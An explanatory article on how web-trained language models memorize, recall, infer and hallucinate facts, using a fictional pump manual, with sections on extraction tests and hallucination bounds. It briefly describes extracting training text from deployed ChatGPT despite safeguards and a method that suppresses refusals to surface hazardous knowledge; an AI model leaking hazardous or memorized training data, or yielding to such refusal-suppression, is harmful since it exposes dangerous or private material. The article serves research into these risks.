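# Hazardous Content and Uneven Accuracy in Language Models Trained on Web Text

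## How a model turns web text into answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and similar assistants run on such models. Developers train them on a corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the public web and includes encyclopedia articles, recipes, source code, court filings and gossip. A small part of the corpus is hazardous content, meaning text whose release could enable serious harm, such as weapons-relevant technical knowledge, attack code, working passwords or sensitive personal data. A trained model can reproduce some of this content. The models are also unevenly accurate, often right on subjects that the web covers well and confidently wrong on obscure ones. Both problems start with how training turns text into numbers.

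### From text to weights

Developers first gather text from across the internet, delete duplicates, and filter out some of the harmful or private material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Software then splits the remaining text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the company's datasets at trillions of tokens. Developers of open models give exact figures. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens, or 23.7 terabytes, for Olmo 3, a model family with published training data. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) lists a model trained on 36 trillion. A service manual of 6,000 tokens would make up about a billionth of the Olmo 3 corpus.

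Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained model fills the blank more or less at random, while a trained one favours "right", "around" or "back". After each prediction, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, so that the token that actually followed becomes more probable next time. This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true or whether anyone should repeat it.

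Pretraining produces a model that does little except continue text. Post-training, a later and much smaller stage, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. For Olmo 3, this stage used 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total. Most of the facts in such a model therefore very likely come from pretraining.

To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Under greedy decoding the software always picks the most probable token, which gives the same answer every time. Under sampling it draws at random according to the probabilities, sometimes from only the few most probable tokens, and the same question can then get different answers on different days. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write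 the probability of a whole passage as a product:

P(passage | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. If the model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole passage about one time in 200. At 0.99 per token, it does so about 60% of the time. A model therefore reproduces a long passage reliably only when it gives every token a probability close to 1.

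A trained language model answers from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, rather than by looking up the answer in a store of documents. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering (removing chosen documents before pretraining), used a web corpus of about 500 billion tokens in 409,935,485 documents to train models with roughly 6.9 billion weights. The text takes up about 2 terabytes at four bytes per token, while each model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, call training a lossy compression algorithm, one that keeps some of the information in the data and discards the rest.

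OpenAI says that its models keep no copies of their training data. Its *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) describes them as "learning machines, not databases", but concedes that a model will on rare occasions repeat text, and is more likely to repeat text that appears on many websites. A Munich court reached a different conclusion in November 2025. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025), ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple requests, some exactly and some with slight changes, and the court held that the model itself reproducibly contained them. The judgment was not yet final when Meese wrote, and The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* contrasts it with a British ruling that AI models are not infringing copies. The legal dispute is about what counts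 as a copy. The two accounts are technically compatible, because a model can store weights rather than readable documents and still reproduce lyrics in response to a one-line request.

A model can also use documents supplied at the time of use. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model (GPT-5, say) from the system around it (ChatGPT), which adds a chat interface, web access and other software. When the system runs a search or a user pastes in a file, the text is added to the model's prompt. Researchers call this open-book answering, as opposed to closed-book answering, where the model has only its weights.

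### One pump, four routes and a false answer

Suppose a fictional company, Tarnbeck, makes a water pump called the P7. The pump's service manual is on a single web page, which appears once in the corpus and contains one pressure setting: "Before restarting the pump, set the relief valve to 6.2 bar." The number is harmless, but here it stands in for something that a developer would rather not release.

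If a user types the lines that come just before this sentence in the manual, the model might continue with the manual's own words. Researchers call this word-for-word copying extraction when the copied text comes from memorized training data. They test for it by giving the model the opening of a training document and comparing the continuation with the original. However, a capable model can also predict stock phrases that were not in its training data, and service manuals are full of them. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask for a matched comparison, in which the tester runs the same procedure on similar text that cannot have been in the corpus, such as a manual from after the training date. The tester claims memorization only where the probability of the continuation is too high for predictability to explain. *ParaPO* (2025) presents a post-training method to reduce verbatim reproduction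 of pretraining data. Such a method might suppress the manual's sentence but still let the model give the number in other words.

The user could instead ask, "What should the relief valve on a Tarnbeck P7 be set to?", and get the reply "It needs to be at 6.2 bar." A search for copied text would find nothing, because no run of words matches the manual, but the model has still revealed the fact. This is recall, and Zucchet and colleagues make the same distinction between knowing that Paris is the capital of France and remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". Testing for recall requires questions in fresh wording, and Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built a dataset for this purpose. They trained models on web-style documents about invented events and then asked multiple-choice questions about them. Models trained on terse, structured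 outlines of the events soon memorized the outlines almost word for word, yet improved least on the questions. More varied documents helped more. So a model can be good at copying and poor at recall, and finding no problem with one test is weak evidence that the other would find none.

In their experiment, accuracy also rose on questions about events that the training documents had left out, though by slightly less. Some of the gain therefore apparently came from learning what answers in this invented world tend to look like. A correct "6.2 bar" could be a lucky guess of the same sort, so a tester should also ask about pumps whose manuals were not in the corpus. A developer who wants to prevent such answers can filter the manual out before pretraining or train the model to refuse the question, but these have quite different effects.

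Filtering is less effective against the next route, in which a model combines facts from separate documents. Suppose the developer deletes the manual. The corpus still contains a forum post in which a dealer mentions that the P7's relief valve runs 1.2 bar above the P5's, and a parts list that gives 5 bar for the P5. A model that combines the two can answer 6.2 bar, although no document in the corpus states that figure. This is out-of-context inference, in which the model draws on hints from its training text, with neither the hints nor any written reasoning in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a model names the person who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing down any intermediate steps.

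The best-known experiment on this route, reported in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), gave GPT-3.5 further training only on distances and directions between cities disguised by labels such as "City 50337" and named cities far away. The model could then often say which country a disguised city was in and what people eat there, though the added training text never gave the city's real name. *Connecting the Dots* reports that the ability is unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for complex structures. The experiment also used about 5,000 training examples for each disguised city, far more than two stray remarks about a pump, so inference is probably the least likely route for a fact this obscure. To test for it, a researcher has to remove every explicit statement of the fact from the training text and then ask the model about it. To prevent it, a developer would have to remove the hints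 as well, which can mean cutting a whole subject and losing harmless knowledge.

On the fourth route, the model's weights need not hold the fact. A mechanic uploads the manual, or the system's search tool finds the page, and the model repeats "6.2 bar" from that text. Cooper and colleagues tested an extreme version by asking OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat passages they supplied. It repeated 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it at equal rates, so success at this task is no evidence of memorization. A more useful test is to ask the same question with and without the document, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did to find out which of their questions a strong model could answer unaided. Changing the training corpus does not close this route, because the text is supplied at the time of use. Controlling which files and sites the system can reach, or filtering its output,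 does help.

The model might also reply, "The relief valve on the P7 should be set to 4 bar," which is fluent, specific and false, in the same tone as the correct answer. Researchers call this a hallucination. Part of the cause is that a model learns little from a fact that appears only once in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues observed something similar in small models that they trained on invented biographies. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall, then stopped improving for a while before they began to link particular facts to particular people. As soon as they did, they also made overconfident predictions about people they had never encountered. A model that saw the P7 once may well answer 4 bar if that is a usual setting for pumps of this size.

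False answers and correct inferences may share a mechanism. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that both come from a tendency to associate concepts, even when they have no causal link. The tendency that lets a model infer the right number from the P5 could also lead it to infer a wrong one from an unrelated pump. A false answer leaks nothing, but a mechanic who sets the valve to 4 bar can't tell from the wording that the number is wrong. The remedies for false answers are to give the model the manual, check its answer against the manual, or train it to admit when it does not know.

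### Refusing and not knowing

Suppose the model replies, "I'm sorry, I can't provide that setting." Post-training may have taught it to withhold the number, as OpenAI says it trains its models to avoid answering requests for private information about people. In that case 6.2 bar may still be in the weights, and keeping it secret depends on the model continuing to refuse. Or the model may never have learned the number. Declining for lack of knowledge is abstention, and the term refusal is best kept for declining on safety grounds. The wording of the reply often does not show which one occurred.

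Safety refusals and abstentions, in which a model declines for lack of knowledge, also overlap inside the model. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts and compared the internal activity of six models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Each set had one prompt about something fictional or unsupported, one about something real but sensitive, and an answerable counterpart to each. Both kinds of declining shifted the activity in largely the same direction, and the signals that distinguished them emerged mainly in the later layers. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognized abstentions with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on abstentions managed only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, not far above chance. Son and colleagues kept only clear-cut sets, on which all six models behaved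 as intended, so the results could be less clear for borderline requests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third reason for declining, an unclear question, and also finds that the internal directions partly coincide.

A refusal is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models held hazardous knowledge that they often declined to state, so a score on a knowledge test shows what a model has learned, not what it would tell a user. A model may also refuse a question about the P7 simply because it sounds sensitive, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the model knew the answer.

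Explaining how a model turns web text into answers takes several kinds of evidence. Theory can explain how much a set of weights can hold and why errors on rare facts are expected. Extraction tests measure how much training text a model reproduces word for word, and in tracing studies researchers look for the source of a particular answer in the model and the corpus. Training experiments show what changes when researchers remove, scatter, repeat or falsify documents. Question benchmarks show where released models are right and wrong, and trials with people test whether the answers help anyone do a hazardous task. Records from security work show which errors turn up in practice and what catches them.

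## What theory predicts: limited storage and errors on rare facts

Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Everything it can state without looking it up must fit in those parameters, from English spelling to details of an obscure pump's relief valve. This limit explains some false answers. Others would occur even with unlimited storage, because a training corpus omits many facts and ordinary pretraining still rewards a model for imitating text that states them.

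### How much the weights can hold

Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. Recording a birthday as one of 365 days takes about 8.5 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on synthetic facts with the structure "USA, capital, Washington D.C." They estimated that the models held 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when they stored each parameter in only 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

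Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure with a different method. They trained small models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such strings have no grammar or patterns, so a model can predict one only by storing it. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each string contains exactly 704. The researchers measured memorization as the number of bits that the trained model's predictions saved in describing the strings. As they enlarged the dataset, the saving rose and then levelled off. For one model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, the information in roughly 36,000 strings.

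The storage limit across their models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, which they summarize as 3.6. Doubling the bits used for each parameter therefore increased the amount a model could store by less than 10%.

The two estimates agree on the order of magnitude, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits. The exact figure depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and got only 0.78 bits per parameter. These figures are upper limits that models reach after many repetitions. Morris and colleagues ran a million training steps of 2,048 strings each, so a model with 4 million strings to learn saw each one about 500 times. The service manual for the Tarnbeck P7, the fictional pump from the previous section, appears only once in its corpus.

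At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The Olmo 3 corpus averages about four bytes per token, and at that rate 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues put the same 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes, which is less than half a byte per token and looks too low for raw text. Even that would be about 2,000 times the model's capacity.

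These ratios exaggerate the shortage because they compare raw text with compressed knowledge. Text is redundant, and if a good compressor shrank the 60 terabytes to a tenth of that size, the ratio would fall to about 1,700. Web pages also repeat the same facts, and a model that has learned the capital of France from one page needs no extra room for the next million pages that mention it. Learning rules saves even more space, since a model that can add doesn't need to store sums. Single facts are also small. At 2 bits per parameter, 8 billion parameters could hold about 1.9 billion birthdays, if they held nothing else and the names took no space. The ratios therefore show that a model can't contain a copy of its whole corpus, but they don't rule out its having stored any particular sentence.

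A learner short of storage may also keep a fact imprecisely. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) analyse a learner that must store its facts in a fixed number of bits, and they separate its errors on facts it never saw from its errors on facts it saw but stored badly. The minimum error rate from bad storage comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. If the learner has only half of the 8.5 bits that each birthday needs, the standard formula gives a minimum error rate of about 39%, even though every birthday was in the training data. Adding a fact to the corpus therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will get it right, though Wang and colleagues don't offer their analysis as a complete theory of hallucination.

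Imprecise storage can also produce confident mistakes. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that a learner with limited memory stores random facts most efficiently by giving high confidence to some false statements, rather than by forgetting some facts and abstaining. This holds even with perfect data and optimal training. They compare such a memory to a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that checks whether an item is on a list and saves space by sometimes accepting an item that isn't. With 5 bits per birthday, a memory can at best narrow 365 days down to about 11, leaving about ten false dates that can't be distinguished from the true one. The proof covers an idealized setting with no patterns to exploit, but Guo and Li report the same behaviour in experiments on synthetic and real data.

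### Why an accurate learner keeps oddities

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a model can lose accuracy if it learns the common patterns and ignores whatever appears once, even though this may seem sensible when storage is limited. His argument concerns classification, in which a program learns to label examples. It starts from the observation that real data often have a long tail: a few kinds of example are very common, and a great many kinds are each rare.

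Suppose a program learns to sort web pages by subject, and its training set contains only one page on bell-founding, labelled "music". The program can't tell from one example whether the label is a mistake or the page belongs to a rare kind that will turn up again. If it ignores the page, it will probably mislabel the next one on bell-founding. That hardly matters for one subject, but a long tail contains thousands of such subjects, which together make up a substantial share of future pages. A learner therefore has to fit its one-off examples, including some useless ones, to come close to the best possible accuracy. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, likewise states that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of a rare group during training.

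Feldman calls a label memorized if the program gets it right after training on the example but probably wouldn't have without it. This is a much weaker condition than being able to recite a passage. Feldman's theorem is about labels and doesn't cover text, but the idea plausibly extends to text because the next token is a kind of label for the text before it. For example, "6.2" is the label for a stretch of pump manual that occurs once.

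The theory has some empirical support. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, Feldman and Zhang confirmed it on image classification. Zheng and Jiang (2022) say in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* that they were the first to test it on language tasks. The survey also cautions that the theoretical settings may not closely resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extended the argument to examples that combine rare items, on which a learner can do better if it has memorized the items separately. If that holds for language models, memorizing obscure remarks about the P5 and the P7 would also help a model infer the setting that no document states.

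### Counting what the corpus leaves out

Rare examples give a learner a reason to memorize, and *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) points out that they also indicate how much evidence is missing. The idea goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose one statement is picked at random from a sample and set aside. If no other statement in the sample gives the same fact, that fact would be new to someone who had read only the rest. The share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate, therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will give a fact that is not in the sample.

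*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) turns this into a bound on false output. It separates systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, from arbitrary ones, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn a rule for systematic facts but not for arbitrary ones. If half of all posts about lunches report something that no other post mentions, then about half of future posts will also report something new. A model that is calibrated in the paper's sense, meaning that its output matches the statistics of real text, will produce new lunch reports just as often. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model has no information about what these people ate and the possible false reports vastly outnumber the true ones.

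The formal bound subtracts several terms from the singleton rate. One of them is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. This term is negligible for statements about lunches, because the number of possible false ones is enormous. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and subtracting it removes most of the bound.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, repaired this by starting from a simpler task: telling valid statements from false ones. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take the test. If there are |E| plausible falsehoods, the tester counts the model's verdict as "valid" when it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, and as "false" otherwise. Then:

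rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually much smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof covers two kinds of test error. In the first, the model wrongly passes a falsehood. It then generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|, while the falsehood makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the generated error is at least twice the test error. In the second, the model wrongly fails some valid statements, which make up, say, 10% of real text and therefore 5% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its own output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are few valid statements and each has a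 probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 10% must therefore be false, which is again about twice the test error.

Writing a true statement is thus at least as hard as recognizing one. If the corpus never mentions a person's birthday, nothing in the training data favours the true date, so any classifier judging statements about that birthday is wrong half the time on average. The lower bound on the error rate in writing is about twice the classification error rate, so for such facts it is about equal to the share of facts that are unseen. The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, estimates this share.

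### Ten thousand birthdays

For facts of this kind, with N statements in the sample, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(false answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 2,000 people appear exactly once in a sample of 10,000 birthday statements, the singleton rate is 20%. The divisor is the number of statements, which is larger than the number of people because some birthdays, such as Einstein's, may appear dozens of times. A calibrated model asked about birthdays in the same proportions should then be wrong at least about 20% of the time. The term for false answers lowers this bound by 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

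The term with N is harder to ignore. For a sample of 10,000 statements it is 0.90, so the formal bound guarantees nothing. At 100 million statements it shrinks to 0.015, and a singleton rate of 20% then guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% if the model is perfectly calibrated. For the smaller sample, 20% is a fairly good estimate but not a proven minimum. The supplement to Kalai and colleagues' revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), quotes a sharper result on Turing's estimator. In a sample of 10,000, the unseen share lies within about 6 points of the singleton rate with 99% probability.

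A model can get all 2,000 once-mentioned birthdays right and still fit the theorem. The supplement describes a calibrated learner that memorizes every birthday in the sample and guesses only about people it has never seen, and its error rate is also close to the singleton rate. The 2,000 people are a gauge of how many others the sample missed. If a real model also gets some of the 2,000 wrong, the likely reasons are limited storage and too little repetition, and those errors add to the ones it makes about people it has never seen.

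Fabricated references show why both accounts are necessary. Kalai and Vempala observe that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, so their bound does not explain why models invent titles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. The language model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. A related model that spells the word out before answering gets it right.

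### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know" when asked about people it has never seen. Models often guess instead, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how developers and leaderboards score them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. A model that picks a random date for an unknown birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while a model that abstains scores nothing. Under this rule, guessing never lowers the expected score and nearly always raises it, however unsure the model is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might be right but a blank always gets zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for abstaining.

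Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". If the model is right with probability p, an answer earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points, and the average becomes 4p − 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points by answering, one that is 70% sure loses 0.2, and at 75% it makes no difference. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would move the break-even point to two thirds.) A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9.

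In the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have left it out. When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty level.

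At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, even though the instructions stated the penalty for an error. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. So these models either overestimated their chances of answering correctly or could estimate them but failed to act on the estimate.

The arithmetic of the scoring argument is sound, but the claim that scoring leads to hallucinations is weaker. The experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a safeguard, but it didn't retrain a model under the new rules to test whether hallucinations declined. OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Developers who select models by accuracy probably end up with models that guess, but how much of the problem this explains remains unclear.

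### What the bound assumes

The singleton bound depends on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues have a good reason to expect this after pretraining. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements. OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4 are consistent with this. The model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after post-training. A small δ is a weak requirement, though, because even a useless model that gives every plausible statement the same probability satisfies it perfectly.

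The bound may not apply to an assistant that has been through post-training. A calibrated base model produces "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text. If post-training teaches it to say so whenever it is unsure, its output stops matching that text, δ grows, and the guaranteed minimum of errors can fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it models English very poorly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* therefore makes a narrower claim than its title suggests, and Kalai and Vempala themselves warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

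Search avoids the bound in a different way, because an answer drawn from retrieved text doesn't depend on what the training corpus contained. If the search finds nothing, the system must again either guess or abstain, and ordinary scoring still favours guessing.

The theorem also assumes that facts are arbitrary, meaning that every possible answer is equally likely and knowing one answer doesn't help the model guess another. This is nearly true of birthdays but not of relief valve settings. Pumps of similar size have similar settings, so a model that has never seen the P7 could have a fair chance of guessing 6.2 bar. For such facts, the true error rate could be well below the singleton rate. Other differences from the theorem's assumptions can raise the error rate. Real corpora contain mistakes, the same fact has many wordings, and users ask about things in different proportions from the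 web. For yes-or-no questions, which have only one false answer, the correction 2/1 exceeds the singleton rate, so Kalai and colleagues need a separate theorem.

Later theorists have mostly refined the result. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all from the claim that it does so at a rate close to the share of unseen facts. It also shows that Kalai and Vempala's general bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large relative to the pool of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts, and it derives further lower bounds to complement theirs. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that the strength of the calibration condition depends on how finely one groups statements before comparing the model with real text. These refinements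 don't undermine the basic intuition, but they are a reason to treat a singleton rate as a rough forecast.

Other theorists reach more pessimistic conclusions because they set a stricter requirement. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can agree with a computable "ground truth" function on every possible input. This seems to contradict the question-and-answer program that never hallucinates, probably because Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a failure to match the true answer, while Kalai and colleagues don't count it against a model. The difference matters to a mechanic with a P7, because he will check the manual if the model abstains but not if it gives him a wrong number.

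To abstain, a model also needs some internal sign of doubt. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models have one, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model's probabilities can reflect this doubt even when the wording of its answer does not.

### Stored or guessed

A model may store a fact that appears once in the corpus in its weights and later leak it, or fail to store it and later guess. Averages give a rough estimate of the odds. If 28.8 billion bits were spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, each token would get about 0.002 bits, and the 6,000-token P7 manual would get about 11.5. That is roughly enough for one pressure setting, but reciting the whole manual would take 18,000 bits if general knowledge of English left even 3 bits of uncertainty per token.

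Models don't spread their capacity evenly. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more deduplicated English text than it could hold, and found that the documents it memorized most were typically those with the rarest words. It could reproduce an entire Japanese sequence from a single token. General patterns predict unusual text poorly, so memorizing it improves the model's predictions a lot. The model and dataset were small, so extraction tests on full-sized models are a better guide to how often this happens in practice. But the result shows that rarity doesn't prevent memorization, and a model might memorize a rare string of characters in otherwise ordinary text.

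A random password is the clearest example of a fact that a model must store to reproduce. Nothing else in the corpus predicts it, so a model that hasn't stored it has practically no chance of producing it, and a correct answer is strong evidence of storage. A correct pump setting is weaker evidence, since the model could have inferred it or made a lucky guess.

The theory also suggests a conflict between preventing copying and keeping answers accurate, because repetition in the training data makes a model more likely both to copy a passage and to recall a fact. A developer who deletes duplicate documents lowers the risk of copying, but may leave a useful fact with a single mention, which makes a false answer about it more likely. This effect is smaller if other documents give the fact in different words. Filtering out a hazardous document prevents the model from storing it but doesn't by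 itself teach the model to abstain, so the model is likely to give a confident wrong answer in place of a dangerous correct one.

Whether a model stores a particular fact can also depend on its training mixture and its size. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* describes work from 2025 in which researchers mixed random facts with more structured data and found that small changes in the mixture could abruptly change what a model used its capacity for. A larger model should also have more room for rare facts. A developer who tests a small model on the P7, gets 4 bar and concludes that the model learned nothing from the manual could find that the next, larger version, trained on the same text, answers 6.2.

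## Extraction tests: how much training text comes out word for word

Theory only roughly predicts which passages a model stores, so researchers also use extraction tests to measure storage directly. Published results range from under 1% of Wikipedia passages to almost all of a Harry Potter novel. Much of that difference comes from which text the researchers tested and what they counted as a success.

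### One attempt or many

The standard test splits 100 tokens of training text in half. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, and counts an extraction if the model's next 50 tokens exactly match the second half, the suffix. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe this as the most common procedure, both in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models. A tester can also slide the 100-token window along a document to find which parts the model reproduces. Moving the window one token at a time through the 6,000-token service manual of the Tarnbeck P7, the fictional pump from the earlier examples, would take 5,901 tests.

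Testers usually run the standard test with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so one attempt is enough. But assistants mostly sample their tokens, so a passage can come out on some attempts and not others.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. After a prefix from the novel, Llama 1 13B, an early open model from Meta, had a 14.31% chance of producing the exact suffix. Its greedy continuation had slightly different wording and a probability of 14.77%. The standard test checks only the greedy continuation, so it recorded no extraction, even though the model would reproduce the passage exactly about once in every seven attempts.

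The probabilistic version of the test reports that probability instead of a yes or no. It doesn't require any sampling. The tester feeds the model the whole passage, reads off the probability of each suffix token and multiplies them to get p, the chance of an exact match on one try. The chance of at least one match in n independent tries is then

P(at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 0.01 for a passage of the P7 manual, which takes an average probability of about 91% per token. The model fails to produce the passage on any one try with probability 0.99, and on all of 230 tries with probability 0.99^230, or about 0.10. The passage therefore appears at least once in 230 tries about 90% of the time. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give the same relation solved for the number of tries:

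n ≥ log(1 − target chance) / log(1 − p)

For a 90% chance, the *Gatsby* passage needs 15 tries, and a passage with p = 0.001 needs about 2,300.

The tester knows what the suffix should be, but an outsider would have to pick it out from the wrong ones. Of the 230 tries at p = 0.01, only two or three would contain the right passage on average. Choosing the most probable version doesn't always work, since the most probable version that the researchers show in the *Gatsby* case was slightly wrong. An error that small hardly matters in a novel, but in a pump manual one wrong token could change 6.2 bar to 4 bar.

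Exact matching can also understate what a model has stored, because a passage with one changed comma fails the test. The *Gatsby* study therefore also counts near-verbatim copies, which differ from the original by no more than a few inserted, deleted or replaced tokens. Three such versions of the *Gatsby* suffix, including the exact one, had a combined probability of about 36%. Adding up the probabilities of all versions is impossible in practice, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing at most two tokens in a 50-token suffix gives more than a trillion variants. The study instead follows only the most probable continuations, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the total. This takes roughly as much computation as drawing 20 samples, while a reliable estimate by random sampling can take about 100,000 samples. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public training corpus, the share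 of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when near-verbatim copies were included.

Whether an extraction test should count near-verbatim copies depends on the harm being tested for. Five wrong words in a leaked chapter make little difference, but a password doesn't work if even one character is wrong.

Luo and colleagues credit Carlini and colleagues with showing, in 2021, that an outsider could extract hundreds of training sequences word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some of those sequences were rare and sensitive. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) summarizes follow-up work by Carlini and colleagues, which found that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the length of the prompt. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from a deployed version of ChatGPT despite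 its safeguards. These experiments established that extraction happens, but left more room for argument about how much of the output that matches training text is memorized.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

A model can produce a sentence exactly without having stored it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, in which Cooper and colleagues set out the matched comparison, demonstrates this with an existing method that treats a model as having memorized a sentence if a prompt shorter than the sentence can make the model produce it. With a relaxed criterion for success, the method worked on Llama 2 13B for both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made at the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training. Success with this method therefore can't show that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though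 it may well have.

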